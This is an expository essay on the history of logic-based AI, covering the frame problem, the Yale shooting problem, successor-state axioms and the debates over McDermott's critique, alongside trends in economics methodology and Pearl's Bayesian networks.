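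McCarthy and Hayes agreed that the notation would eventually have to express the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. It was unclear how to do this for a sentence about all objects, and people don't ordinarily have the information to supply the numbers. Instead they sketched a rule by which a program could conclude that a telephone call will probably succeed if calls normally do and nothing in its stored information contradicts this. They warned that the idea was very tentative and might prove useless.

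Ordinary logic can't contain such a rule, because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Whatever is true in every model of the old premises is also true in those models that satisfy the new ones. In a non-monotonic logic, new facts can make a reasoner withdraw a conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who meets his advisor on Thursdays. He assumes they will meet next Thursday, and drops the assumption when he learns that the advisor will be away.

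Around 1980, McCarthy, Reiter, and McDermott with Jon Doyle published three logics in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. *Defeasible Reasoning* notes that the frame problem led them to the idea, and that they did not know philosophers had been studying this kind of reasoning for decades.

Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if you believe α, and β is consistent with what you believe, conclude γ". Such rules can conflict. Suppose Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally aren't, and Nixon is both. If we apply the Quaker rule first, we conclude that he is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. If we apply the Republican rule first, we conclude that he isn't. Each choice produces a consistent set of beliefs, which Reiter called an extension. A cautious reasoner accepts only what belongs to every extension, and so doesn't conclude either that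 Nixon is a pacifist or that he isn't.

In McCarthy's circumscription, we choose a property and assume that it applies to as few things as the axioms allow. A model M of the axioms is minimal in the property P if no other model of the axioms is identical to M except that P applies to a proper subset of the things it applies to in M. A sentence follows by circumscription if it is true in all the minimal models.

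To apply this to the frame problem, McCarthy introduced a property Ab, for "abnormal". Ab(f, e, s) means that something about event e in situation s stops fact f from being true. One axiom then replaces all the frame axioms: if f is true in s and Ab(f, e, s) is false, then f is true in result(e, s). We add the few abnormalities we know about, such as that painting the chair blue stops it from being red, and circumscribe Ab. The axioms don't require moving the chair to be abnormal for its new colour, so we conclude that it is still blue in the garden.

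### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tested this solution on a very small story. A man is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots him. They used four axioms, where T(f, s) means that f is true in s:

1. T(Alive, S₀). The man is alive at the start.
2. T(Loaded, result(load, s)). After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. T(Loaded, s) → Ab(Alive, shoot, s) ∧ T(Dead, result(shoot, s)). Shooting him with a loaded gun leaves him dead, and is abnormal with respect to his being alive.
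4. T(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, e, s) → T(f, result(e, s)). Facts persist unless something is abnormal.

Every model contains at least one abnormality. If there were none before the shot, the gun would stay loaded during the wait, and the shot would then be abnormal by axiom 3. Any model with exactly one abnormality is therefore minimal, and there are two such models.

| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one abnormality |
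|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | Shooting ends his being alive |
| Unintended model | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive, not loaded | Waiting ends the gun's being loaded |

In the second model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the victim lives. The axioms allow this, though they don't list it as an effect of waiting, and it avoids an abnormality later. A conclusion follows only if it is true in both models, so we can't conclude whether the victim lives or dies.

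Hanks and McDermott explained how the second model arises. If we begin at the first situation and assume at each step that everything is normal, the gun stays loaded and the shot kills. If we begin at the end, we first assume that the man stayed alive through the shot, as he normally would through any event. The gun must then have been unloaded, so something abnormal happened during the wait. People reason forward about such stories, but circumscription ignores time and only compares sets of abnormalities. Neither of these two sets contains the other, so it allows both models. Hanks and McDermott found the same pair of outcomes in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, and also when they replaced the situation calculus with a different notation for time.

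Others soon proposed repairs. Yoav Shoham's logic prefers models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, so it selects the model in which the man dies. Vladimir Lifschitz generalized circumscription to let its user specify which abnormalities to avoid first. But Shoham's rule fails when we reason backwards from an observation. If Clara parks her car in the morning and finds it gone in the evening, the rule implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that the rule would also be wrong if several years passed between the wait and the shot, because nobody would then expect the gun to still be loaded.

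Their deeper objection was that the repairs did not fulfil McCarthy's hope that one simple extension of logic would give sensible conclusions on any subject. A researcher now first decides which conclusions are sensible and then looks for a form of circumscription that yields them, so the rule about time is the real theory and the circumscription axiom adds nothing to it. This is a strong objection to the claim that circumscription explains common sense, but it doesn't show that the notation is useless. Writing a rule of preference down precisely makes it easier to discover that it is wrong, as Shoham's was about the car.

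The episode partly supports the charge of premature mathematization. Hanks and McDermott wrote that logicians had mostly ignored practical problems in order to study technical details, while people working on stories or conversation used default rules and hoped that the logic would justify them. With a few exceptions, nobody had checked whether the logics gave the intended answers. Hanks and McDermott's test needed four axioms and three events, and came six years after the first papers on these logics. However, McDermott had helped to invent one of the logics that failed the test, much as Debreu proved the definitive theorem about the limits of his own theory. The field also paid attention to the result. The paper won a best-paper award at the main American AI conference, and Hanks and McDermott published a revised version as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). By 1989 there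 had been so many responses that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, wondered what another could contribute.

### Reiter's successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that uses only ordinary logic. It rests on an idea that Andrew Haas and others had already used, which *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* calls explanation closure. Suppose we know that only painting and dyeing can change an object's colour. If nobody has painted or dyed the cat, its colour has not changed, and we need no separate axioms about walking or carrying.

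Reiter turned this into a recipe. For each fluent F, collect all the ways in which an action a can make F true, and call this condition γ⁺. Collect all the ways in which it can make F false, and call this γ⁻. Then assume that both lists are complete. If F was false and is now true, γ⁺ must have been met, and if F was true and is now false, γ⁻ must have been met. As long as no action meets both conditions at once, these assumptions and the effect axioms combine into a single successor-state axiom:

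F(x, do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(x, a, s) ∨ [F(x, s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(x, a, s)]

Reiter writes result(a, s) as do(a, s). In words, F is true after an action exactly when either the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action doesn't make it false.

If we add an action of unloading the gun to the Yale story, the axioms for its two fluents are:

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ [Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload]

Alive(do(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)]

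The gun is loaded after the first action. The second action, waiting, does not unload it, so the third action, shooting, kills the man. The first axiom rules out a gun that unloads itself, so there is no second model.

The saving comes from the variable a, which covers every action at once. Soutchanski counts one successor-state axiom for each fluent, plus one axiom for each action stating when that action is possible. With 100 fluents and 100 actions, 200 axioms replace 20,000. The count leaves out the sentences stating that any two actions are different, such as waiting and unloading. There are 4,950 such pairs, but these sentences are routine, and a programming language can treat different names as different actions without them. Each successor-state axiom is short only if few actions affect its fluent, which is usually the case.

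Soutchanski says that this approach solves the frame problem "sometimes", and lists its requirements. Actions must have definite results, which excludes tossing a coin. They must happen one at a time, take no time, and involve no continuous change. Whoever writes the axioms must also work out all indirect effects in advance, so the axiom for the spoon's location has to mention moving the cup. Brachman and Levesque (2005) add in their lecture notes that no one else can take hidden actions. Reiter also assumed that the axioms state every condition an action needs to be possible, which means ignoring the torn page and the broken telephone line.

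Researchers later relaxed several of these restrictions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved". Deduction can still be slow. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher 1999) distinguishes the representational problem of stating what doesn't change from the inferential problem of working it out. Successor-state axioms solve the first. If Anna waits a thousand times before shooting, a program that reasons with Reiter's axioms has to work through a thousand steps to establish that the gun is still loaded.

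The assumption that the lists are complete also raises the philosophers' question again. We can use Reiter's recipe to write down that only unloading empties a gun, but not to find out whether that is true. If Ben can take the cartridges out while nobody is looking, a program with these axioms will still conclude that the man is dead. A designer can be confident in such a list for a warehouse where machines perform every action, but for a kitchen she would have to know in advance everything that might matter there.

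## The critics of logicist AI and the answers they got, 1965 to 1991

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, had argued since 1965 that nobody could write down in advance everything that might matter in a kitchen. He made his case in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The title compares AI researchers to alchemists, who took a few early successes as a sign that they would soon make gold.

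Dreyfus held that people see what is relevant without examining facts one at a time. A chess master looks at the board, notices that one corner is weak, and only then starts to calculate moves. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculating "counting out", and argued that programs could only count out. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that the world consists of separate facts whose meaning doesn't depend on context. For example, whether a chair is in the way depends on what people are doing in the room. A programmer could write a rule for this, but the program would then need another rule for when the first one applies, and so on without end.

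Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in a 1968 memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". He accused Dreyfus of misunderstanding the programs he criticized and of treating their failures as limits of all computers. Dreyfus had reported that a ten-year-old beat an early chess program, and in 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT.

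Dreyfus answered that he had only described the programs of the time. But his argument implied a limit, because the number of possible positions grows so fast with each move that a player who can't zero in should soon be overwhelmed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus may have been right about how masters play, but he was wrong to infer that a machine would have to play the same way. Deep Blue's win doesn't refute his argument about context, because the rules of chess fix in advance everything that can matter.

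### Frames, and names that promise too much

Minsky turned against logic in a 1974 paper, "A Framework for Representing Knowledge". He proposed storing knowledge in frames, which are unrelated to the frame problem. A frame is a data structure for a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party. It has slots for the cake, guests and presents, with default values that a program uses until it learns otherwise.

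Minsky objected that logic separates facts from advice about how to use them. Axioms let a program draw conclusions but don't specify when it should stop. For example, a program might have the rule that if A is near B, and B is near C, then A is near C. It could prove that Leeds is near London by applying the rule from each house to the next, whereas a person would apply it only once or twice. Minsky also thought that a developing intelligence did not need consistent beliefs.

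Hayes replied in "The Logic of Frames" (1979) that most of Minsky's notation was first-order logic in another form. The party frame amounts to axioms such as "for every birthday party there is a cake". The main exception was defaults, such as the presumption that a present is a toy, and logicists were already working on those. Hayes showed that frames could express little that logic could not. But a frame also groups facts so that a program finds them together when a party comes up, and translating the frame into axioms loses this grouping.

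An early experiment suggests that the loss matters. Birnbaum (1991), in *Rigor mortis*, recalls that in 1969 Cordell Green applied a theorem prover called QA3 to problems written in the situation calculus. On harder problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, QA3's success depended on how Green formulated the axioms. A program may therefore be able to use only one of two sets of axioms that have the same consequences.

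McDermott's first attack, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976), was about the misleading names AI researchers gave their programs and procedures. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may convince himself that it understands something. McDermott advised him to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone else was still convinced. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a well-known program of the late 1950s, had misled people in this way.

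Logicists faced the same danger, because an axiom about boxes seems to contain what we know about boxes. Nils Nilsson, a leading logicist at Stanford, conceded this in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (1987), writing that a designer who gives a machine the sentence "all boxes are green" could just as well write "all G011s are G023s". His remedy was to add sentences until the remaining unintended interpretations no longer matter for the machine's purposes. This is a sensible test, but a designer can't apply it until she knows what the machine is for, and McCarthy had wanted facts that would serve unforeseen purposes.

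### McDermott's recantation

McDermott was a logicist for years, despite his jokes about names. In *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, McDermott (1978) defended defining what each expression stands for. In 1986 he circulated "A Critique of Pure Reason", abandoning a programme he had helped to build. Reichgelt (1987), in a review, listed its targets as Hayes, McCarthy, Bob Moore, James Allen, Jerry Hobbs and McDermott himself. *Computational Intelligence* published the paper with replies in 1987.

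McDermott reconstructed the logicist argument before rejecting it. In that argument, intelligent programs need a lot of knowledge, and researchers should write it down before they write the programs, because people who start with the program will skimp on the knowledge. Without a program, the notation must get its meaning from somewhere else, and Tarski's theory was the only candidate. Researchers can then test their axioms by checking which conclusions follow from them. This test is useful only if a large share of thinking is deduction.

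McDermott argued that "very few interesting inferences are deductions". In one of his examples, we see an empty soda cup and infer that someone drank the soda. This isn't a deduction, because someone might have poured the soda down the sink. He also argued that people make plans without proving that the plans will work. The man in McCarthy's airport example walks to his car without having shown that it will start.

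In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (14 October 1986), McCarthy accepted that the inference from the cup involves more than deduction, but insisted that deduction is essential to it. The guess that Ben drank the soda explains the empty cup only if it implies that the cup would be empty, and checking this takes deduction. He answered the criticism about plans by saying that people first form a simplified model of their situation and then do something very like proving that the plan works within the model. Choosing the model and deciding that it is good enough take other kinds of reasoning.

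An unsigned note in McCarthy's files from the same day, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), turns from which inferences are deductions to which inferences can usefully be made by deduction. Someone who has never studied geometry sees that a triangle has three equal sides and concludes by intuition that its angles are equal too. Once Euclid had supplied axioms, a machine could reach the same conclusion by deduction.

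Nilsson went further and showed how a generalization from experience can become a deduction. A machine that has seen one green emerald can't deduce from that alone that all emeralds are green. But if it also knows that all emeralds share a colour and that a thing has only one colour, it can.

These replies show that deduction can do more than McDermott allowed, but only if someone provides the right premises. The premise that all emeralds share a colour, for example, came from experience rather than deduction. People learned that samples of a mineral tend to be alike in colour and that parked cars don't. Centuries of work had supplied the premises for geometry, but finding them for cups, kitchens and car trips was the unsolved problem.

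### The six defences

McDermott considered six ways to save logicism and rejected all of them. McCarthy's notes answer each in turn.

**Idealization.** A logicist might say that deduction is an idealization of thinking, as the frictionless plane is of motion. McCarthy called this defence correct, but added that we need to understand how people set up and maintain an idealization, which is only partly a matter of deduction. His example was a barometer dropped from a roof. If it takes three seconds to land, the formula s = ½gt² gives a height of about 44 metres. A person needs common sense to choose that formula, decide when to start and stop the watch, and judge that air resistance won't matter.

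The frictionless plane is a good idealization because it keeps gravity, the main cause of the motion. If McDermott was right about how little of our reasoning is deductive, studying deduction alone is a poor idealization, because it leaves out most of reasoning. McCarthy's concession strengthens this worry, because the barometer problem is nearly solved by the time the deduction starts. A logicist could reply that he only means to isolate one real component of thought, which is a reasonable aim but falls well short of a plan for building an intelligent machine.

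Another defence relies on giving ordinary words technical meanings. McCarthy thought this desirable as long as nobody "tries to sneak the extra connotations back in later" without changing the axioms. McDermott had complained in 1976 that researchers do this, though a careful author can avoid it. Knowing whether the technical meanings are right is harder, because without a program to test them, the author has only his own sense of which conclusions should follow.

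People have called both metaphysics and mathematics "the queen of the sciences". Kant recalled the title's use for metaphysics in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, whose name McDermott borrowed. McCarthy wrote only that the defence "also applies". The unsigned note gives a version that appeals to mathematics. Number, geometry, mechanics and probability each became part of deductive mathematics after years of slow foundational work, and according to the note, common-sense physics will take just as long. But people could survey land and weigh goods before the axioms existed, while logicists had no such working practice to formalize except their own everyday reasoning.

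**Metatheory.** If a program's theory allows too many possible deductions, we can write a second theory, a metatheory, about how to use the first. McDermott's example was a program deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key ring. The program needs facts about shapes, sizes and bending wire, and a metatheory could specify which to try first. McDermott answered that there is nothing to say about metatheories in general and too much to say about any particular one. If a metatheory can contain anything, he wrote, "we might as well admit that we are programming after all".

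McCarthy agreed that this was no defence, because the original theory must also be sound. Nilsson thought some advice about using knowledge, such as preferring the inference with the more general conclusion, applies to any problem. He may be right, but Green's difficulty with the Tower of Hanoi suggests that a program also needs advice about the particular problem.

**Deductive technology.** Programmers were already doing useful work in Prolog, a language in which they write facts and rules and the computer searches for a proof. McDermott said that people often mistake logic programming for logic. In Prolog, for instance, the order of the rules can determine whether a program ever stops, but in logic their order doesn't affect what follows from them. McCarthy called the success of logic programming "a good clue" but denied that it could supply all the logic intelligent programs would need.

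**Non-monotonic logic.** McDermott had tested this defence himself with the Yale shooting problem. He also complained that non-monotonic logic is uncomputable. To apply a default, a program must check that no exception follows from the sentences in its database, and no procedure can always tell that a sentence of first-order logic does *not* follow from others.

McCarthy answered in October that the field was less than ten years old, and that his own group had solved the shooting problem in a few months "in a quite general way". He had been more cautious in *Logic in AI* (McCarthy 1986), a draft he began in June, which discussed a similar puzzle. Three blocks stand on a table, and someone tries to put A on B and then B on C. The second move should fail because A is now on top of B, but circumscription also allows the first move to fail for no reason, so that the second succeeds. McCarthy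 considered giving earlier actions priority, but noted that this would not work in general because we sometimes reason about the past from the present. The example of the parked car that vanished before evening confirms this, so his October claim was premature.

In the draft, McCarthy also explains why the puzzle is hard. The axiom "if the first move succeeds, the second fails" is logically equivalent to "at least one of the two moves fails", which treats them alike. McCarthy wanted to express that the first success is a *reason* for the second failure, which ordinary logic cannot do. Birnbaum later argued that we prefer stories in which events have known causes, and asked how the logicists could have missed this. McCarthy had very nearly written it down in 1986, but he lacked a general way to put it into axioms.

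### Replies from other sides

Jon Doyle, who had developed one of the non-monotonic logics with McDermott, agreed with most of the critique but thought McDermott had given up too much. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, Doyle (1987) argued that reasoning is something an agent does, so we should ask whether each step is worth taking. We can validly deduce "the car is at home or it is raining" from "the car is at home", along with any number of other useless conclusions. One agent could be brilliant and another with the same beliefs stupid, because what they want affects which conclusions they bother to draw. Doyle treated a default as a preference for making an assumption, which is computable because the agent doesn't have to test the assumption for consistency against everything else.

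Doyle kept the logicist practice of specifying a program before writing it, and wanted to extend it from beliefs to preferences and plans. McDermott had rejected this practice along with the idea that programs should reason by deduction, but Doyle separated the two. Engineers do the same when they specify software precisely without expecting it to reason by deduction. However, Doyle admitted that most known formal concepts seemed inadequate for describing minds, so researchers who insist on a formal specification will have to use these concepts until someone finds better ones.

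Daniel Bobrow and Mark Stefik built knowledge-based systems at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. They had found that much of what experts know isn't in textbooks, and that experts don't think to mention it until they watch a program do something stupid. In *Searching Beyond Reason* (1987), they therefore recommended repeatedly writing down knowledge, testing it in a program and correcting it. They thought that writing it all down first, from an armchair, was a retreat to "Aristotelian science at its worst".

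They also argued that programming can be principled without deduction to guide it. A proof shows that a line of reasoning is sound but doesn't help anyone find it. To find it, a program needs search methods that can use knowledge as a guide, and researchers can study which problems each method suits.

David Israel, a philosopher at the research institute SRI, began *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987) by comparing McDermott to disillusioned Communists who become more anti-Communist than any conservative, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to be quite like them. Israel wanted first to settle what logicism is. He had argued in 1980 that the inventors of non-monotonic logic were confusing logic with the question of when to give up a belief. Anyone who keeps the two apart can accept that little reasoning is deductive without thinking less of logic.

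In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Carl Hewitt of MIT (1986) complained that all six defences address only what deduction leaves out. He considered inconsistency the deeper problem. A company that raises the price of a product may increase its profits but lose market share. One small theory of the business implies that it should raise the price, another implies that it should not, and we can't choose between them by deduction. If we combine both theories into one set of axioms, we can derive any conclusion, including that the company should give the product away. Hewitt wanted to use deduction within each small theory and settle conflicts between theories by debate and negotiation.

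At a workshop in Dedham, Massachusetts, in June 1987, McCarthy proposed a remedy for inconsistency. According to Birnbaum, the proposal was to add to each belief the condition that the things it concerns are not abnormal, join all the small theories together, and use circumscription to minimize the abnormalities. The result is consistent, but Birnbaum replied that we would no longer know what we had said. Experts had struggled to work out what circumscription implied for three or four axioms about a gun, he argued, and nobody could do it for thousands. His objection is practical, but serious for people who had chosen logic because its sentences have a clear meaning.

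### Nilsson, Birnbaum and Brooks

Many of the arguments appeared in a 1991 volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that grew out of the workshop. Nilsson defended a moderate logicism in which deduction is one component among several. He accepted that logic doesn't help in deciding what to write in it, and added that any approach that stores knowledge as sentences has the same problem. He also accepted that programs use knowledge less efficiently when it is written to suit many uses. But he pointed out that scientists constantly revise their theories too, and nobody concludes from this that the language of physics is useless.

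Birnbaum, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, credited logicists with persuading the field that the content of knowledge matters more than the details of programs. He also accepted that a machine should be able to use the same fact for different purposes, but denied that this requires a description of knowledge independent of *every* use. He argued that researchers could start with a rough account of the knowledge and a rough program, then improve them together. In his view everyone already worked this way, so the formal properties of the early notation deserved little attention.

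Birnbaum also complained that logic was crowding out other topics in AI. A friend of his had suggested that a one-semester graduate introduction to AI cover topics in learning, problem solving and planning. The friend's colleague thought one of the most important things to teach was Herbrand's theorem, a result about proofs in first-order logic. Birnbaum conceded that it would be unfair to judge all logicists by this story, and there is no count of articles or professors for AI like those for economics. He also argued, citing a published remark by Nilsson, that some logicists wanted to define AI by their method, which would exclude vision, emotion and the control of movement.

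Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, rejected the idea of a central store of knowledge. In "Intelligence without Representation", in the same volume, he discussed a standard puzzle in which someone has to get bananas that hang out of reach. A researcher tells a program that a person can move a chair and stand on it, and the program finds the solution. Brooks objected that the researcher had done the hard part by picking those facts out of everything a camera would record in a real room.

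Rodney Brooks's robots had layers of simple behaviours, each linking sensors directly to motors. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, and the next made it wander. One robot, Herbert, collected empty soda cans from the offices of the MIT laboratory without a formal theory of its surroundings.

David Kirsh replied in the same volume, in "Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?", that this method suits tasks in which the robot can sense everything it needs to know. Herbert could detect a chair and avoid it, but it could not sense that a guest would need the chair tomorrow. Later experience fits both Brooks's and Kirsh's views. Brooks co-founded the company that launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002, and machines that have to plan ahead still keep some internal record of things they can't see.

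### Which warnings held up

The best-supported warning is that researchers can't judge a body of knowledge without some idea of its use. Minsky, McDermott, Bobrow and Stefik, and Birnbaum reached it through different arguments, Green's experiment illustrates it, and Nilsson partly conceded it when he tied his test to the machine's purposes. Dreyfus's point about relevance has also held up, at least against programs that reason from hand-written facts and rules. But in 1965 he also suggested that real progress might require a machine quite unlike a digital computer. Language models, which learn statistically from text, now resolve ambiguous sentences on digital computers.

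McCarthy predicted that anyone who devised a new way to express general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic. The designers of language models did not, so he seems to have been wrong. But the logicists were not alone in failing to produce common sense. Before today's models, Brachman and Levesque (2021) wrote in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that arguably no AI system of any kind had ever shown a serious amount of it. They blamed the field's focus on expertise.

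Argument alone persuaded few people. Logicists did most of their work after Dreyfus made his main points in 1965. McCarthy and Nilsson both replied to McDermott and still defended the programme. In his draft, McCarthy wrote that he was not discouraged and would go on using logic even if things were as bad as McDermott claimed, "largely because that's what I know how to do". In the October notes he called logic "the only game in town" and said that defeating it would take a different method that worked a lot better and wasn't logic in disguise. McCarthy gave the lack of an equally general rival as his own reason for keeping logic, whereas it is only a conjectural reason why economists kept their framework.

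McDermott is the main exception, partly because three logics failed on the Yale shooting problem. Researchers had abandoned an earlier hope in a similar way. Bobrow and Stefik recall that in the 1970s many people expected to find a single, exceptionally powerful search method. Those people changed course after no such method appeared and expert systems, which relied on specialized knowledge, began to solve problems recognized as difficult.

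## What replaced the two programmes and what survived

Arguments persuaded few logicists and for years had little visible effect on economists. In *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, Hamermesh (2012) sorted the articles in three leading American journals by method, using one year from each decade. The table gives each method's percentage share.

| Type of article | 1963 | 1973 | 1983 | 1993 | 2003 | 2011 |
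|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure theory | 50.7 | 54.6 | 57.6 | 32.4 | 28.9 | 19.1 |
| Theory with simulation | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| Data from existing sources | 39.1 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 47.8 | 38.5 | 29.9 |
| Data the authors assembled | 8.7 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 8.8 | 17.8 | 34.0 |
| Experiments | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 8.2 |

Pure theory's share of articles was still growing in 1983, a year after Leontief's letter, but had fallen by two-thirds by 2011. Hamermesh (2025), in *The Demographic and Research Styles of Economics Writing*, added the 248 articles that the same journals published in 2024, by which time the decline had stopped. More than half of those articles used experiments or data that the authors had assembled themselves, compared with less than 4 per cent four decades earlier.

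Some of the missing theory may have moved to specialist journals. Hamermesh suggests that theory may have become so hard to follow that editors of general journals cut back on it. Galofré-Vilà's *Network analysis of “top-five” economics journals* (2026) presents a wider count that includes *Econometrica*, the traditional home of mathematical economics. Software sorted 7,628 articles from 2000 to 2024 by the wording of their titles and abstracts. Microeconomics, where much of the pure theory belongs, lost ground in four of the five journals, including *Econometrica*.

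### Data, computers and natural experiments

Hamermesh's possible causes include cheaper computing, the creation of economics laboratories, and the internet, which made it easier to assemble data from scattered sources. Computing can't be the whole explanation, because Backhouse and Cherrier found no correlation between how much computation an approach needed and how much prestige it gained after the 1970s. Two of the most computationally demanding approaches of the 1960s and 1970s were applied general equilibrium models and the large forecasting models that Lucas attacked. In another article, *The Age of the Applied Economist*, Backhouse and Cherrier (2017) argue that economists also changed how they saw the relation between theory and applied work, and came to respect applied work more.

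Economists also learned to get more convincing answers from data. In a natural experiment, some event affects one group of people and leaves a similar group alone. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from 4.25 to 5.05 dollars an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the lower rate. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the change. Average employment per restaurant, counted in full-time jobs, went from 20.44 to 21.03 in New Jersey and from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania. If New Jersey would otherwise have followed Pennsylvania, the higher wage added

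(21.03 − 20.44) − (21.17 − 23.33) = 2.75 jobs.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. The simplest competitive model predicts that a higher minimum wage will reduce employment, so the result counted against that model. Other economists used payroll records to dispute Card and Krueger's figures, and questioned whether the two states were comparable. Both sides could look for more evidence on these points, whereas weakening the assumptions of an existence proof could not have settled how the minimum wage affects employment.

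In *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, Angrist and Pischke (2010) credit research designs of this kind with making empirical economics more believable. They found the designs common in work on labour, health and education but still rare in macroeconomics. In *Tracking the Credibility Revolution across Fields*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) searched about 44,000 papers for the names of such methods. In 2024 these names appeared in 63 per cent of applied microeconomic papers, 47 per cent of finance papers, and 39 per cent of papers in macroeconomics and the remaining fields. A paper can mention a method without using it, so these figures are better for comparing fields than for measuring how many economists run natural experiments.

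### Where equilibrium models stayed

Macroeconomists have fewer chances to make such comparisons. When a central bank raises interest rates for a whole country, no part of the country keeps the old rate. Comparing regions that the change affects differently measures only the difference in its effects, because any effect the regions share cancels out.

Most macroeconomists therefore still work with equilibrium models, usually dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan over many periods while random shocks disturb the economy. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) argues that policy makers have to judge the relative strength of the forces a policy sets off in different parts of the economy, and defends DSGE models as the leading framework for doing so.

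Glandon, Kuttner and colleagues (2021), in *Macroeconomic Research, Present and Past*, read 1,894 articles published between 1980 and 2018. Of the articles from 2016 to 2018, 70 per cent featured formal models prominently, and only 10 per cent set out to test a theory. Many of the others adjusted a model until it reproduced chosen features of the data. Such a match is weak evidence for the model, because a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce many features of the data even if it is wrong.

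In 2009 Kirman complained that these models had developed "as if the criticism did not exist". That was less true a decade later. Glandon and colleagues report that nearly a third of the DSGE papers from 2016 to 2018 included people who differ from one another, whereas representative agents had predominated ten years earlier. Nearly half of all the papers from those years modelled the financial sector or its imperfections. Macroeconomists had answered some of the complaints about false assumptions without giving up the framework.

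### Romer's complaint about "mathiness"

Paul Romer, a leading growth theorist, made a different complaint about mathematics in economics. In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), he used "mathiness" for a style that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. One of his examples is a model by Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott in which "location" is an input to production. Location has no unit of measurement, and its supply is proportional to the number of residents. Romer asked whether a 70-year-old retiree adds as much location as a five-year-old child. McDermott had made the same objection to naming a procedure UNDERSTAND.

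In another example, Lucas and Benjamin Moll claimed that two accounts of growth are observationally equivalent. To simplify, suppose an economy stagnates until a breakthrough and then grows at 2 per cent a year. If the chance of a breakthrough each year is β, every economy with β above zero eventually grows at 2 per cent. But if β is one in a million, someone watching for a century will almost certainly see no growth. The growth rate we find depends on whether we first let time go to infinity or first let β shrink to zero, so the stagnant economy is not equivalent to one that is already growing. Romer and others pointed this out to Lucas and Moll, who published the claim anyway.

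Romer feared that economic theory would become like Akerlof's market for used cars. Readers can't easily tell careful mathematics from mathiness, so after enough disappointments they would stop trusting either, and theorists would stop doing the careful kind. His complaint is nearly the opposite of the charge of premature mathematization, because he was defending mathematical theory and later named Debreu as a model of the precision he wanted.

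Andolfatto (2015), a macroeconomist, replied on his blog that much of the quarrel was about English. Romer had objected to a sentence in which Lucas wrote that knowledge embodied in books and machines "does not by itself" sustain growth. Andolfatto read this as "does not necessarily", which makes the sentence true. Romer also accused a group of growth theorists of treating price-taking as dogma. Andolfatto answered that he had assumed it in one of his own papers for convenience, and that other assumptions suit other questions. Both replies are fair, but neither addresses Lucas and Moll's claim, where the mistake is in the mathematics. Bruegel's *Mathiness in economics*, a survey of the debate, reports a further reply from Joshua Gans, who pointed out that a few anecdotes can't show that the problem is widespread.

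Romer made a broader attack a year later in "The Trouble With Macroeconomics". According to Noahpinion's *The new heavyweight macro critics* (2016), he accused business-cycle theorists of following revered elders and ignoring data, such as the American recessions of the early 1980s, which he saw as obvious evidence that monetary policy affects the real economy.

### Probability instead of proof

In AI, probability was the first strong rival to logic. McCarthy and Hayes had objected in 1969 that people don't have the information to supply the probabilities. Thirty yes-or-no facts have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations, and a complete account needs a probability for each. In *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988), Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed how to use far fewer probabilities.

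In Pearl's method, we draw an arrow to each fact from the facts that directly influence it, which are called its parents. The result is a Bayesian network. The probability of any combination of facts x₁ to xₙ is then

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

If no fact has more than three parents, each fact needs at most eight numbers, one for each combination of its parents' values. A network of thirty facts therefore needs at most 240 numbers.

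Pearl often used the example of a burglar alarm that small earthquakes can also set off. Suppose burglaries happen on one night in 1,000 and earthquakes on two nights in 1,000, independently, and that either always triggers the alarm. When Anna hears the alarm, the probability of a burglary rises from 0.001 to about a third. When the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability falls back to 0.001, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

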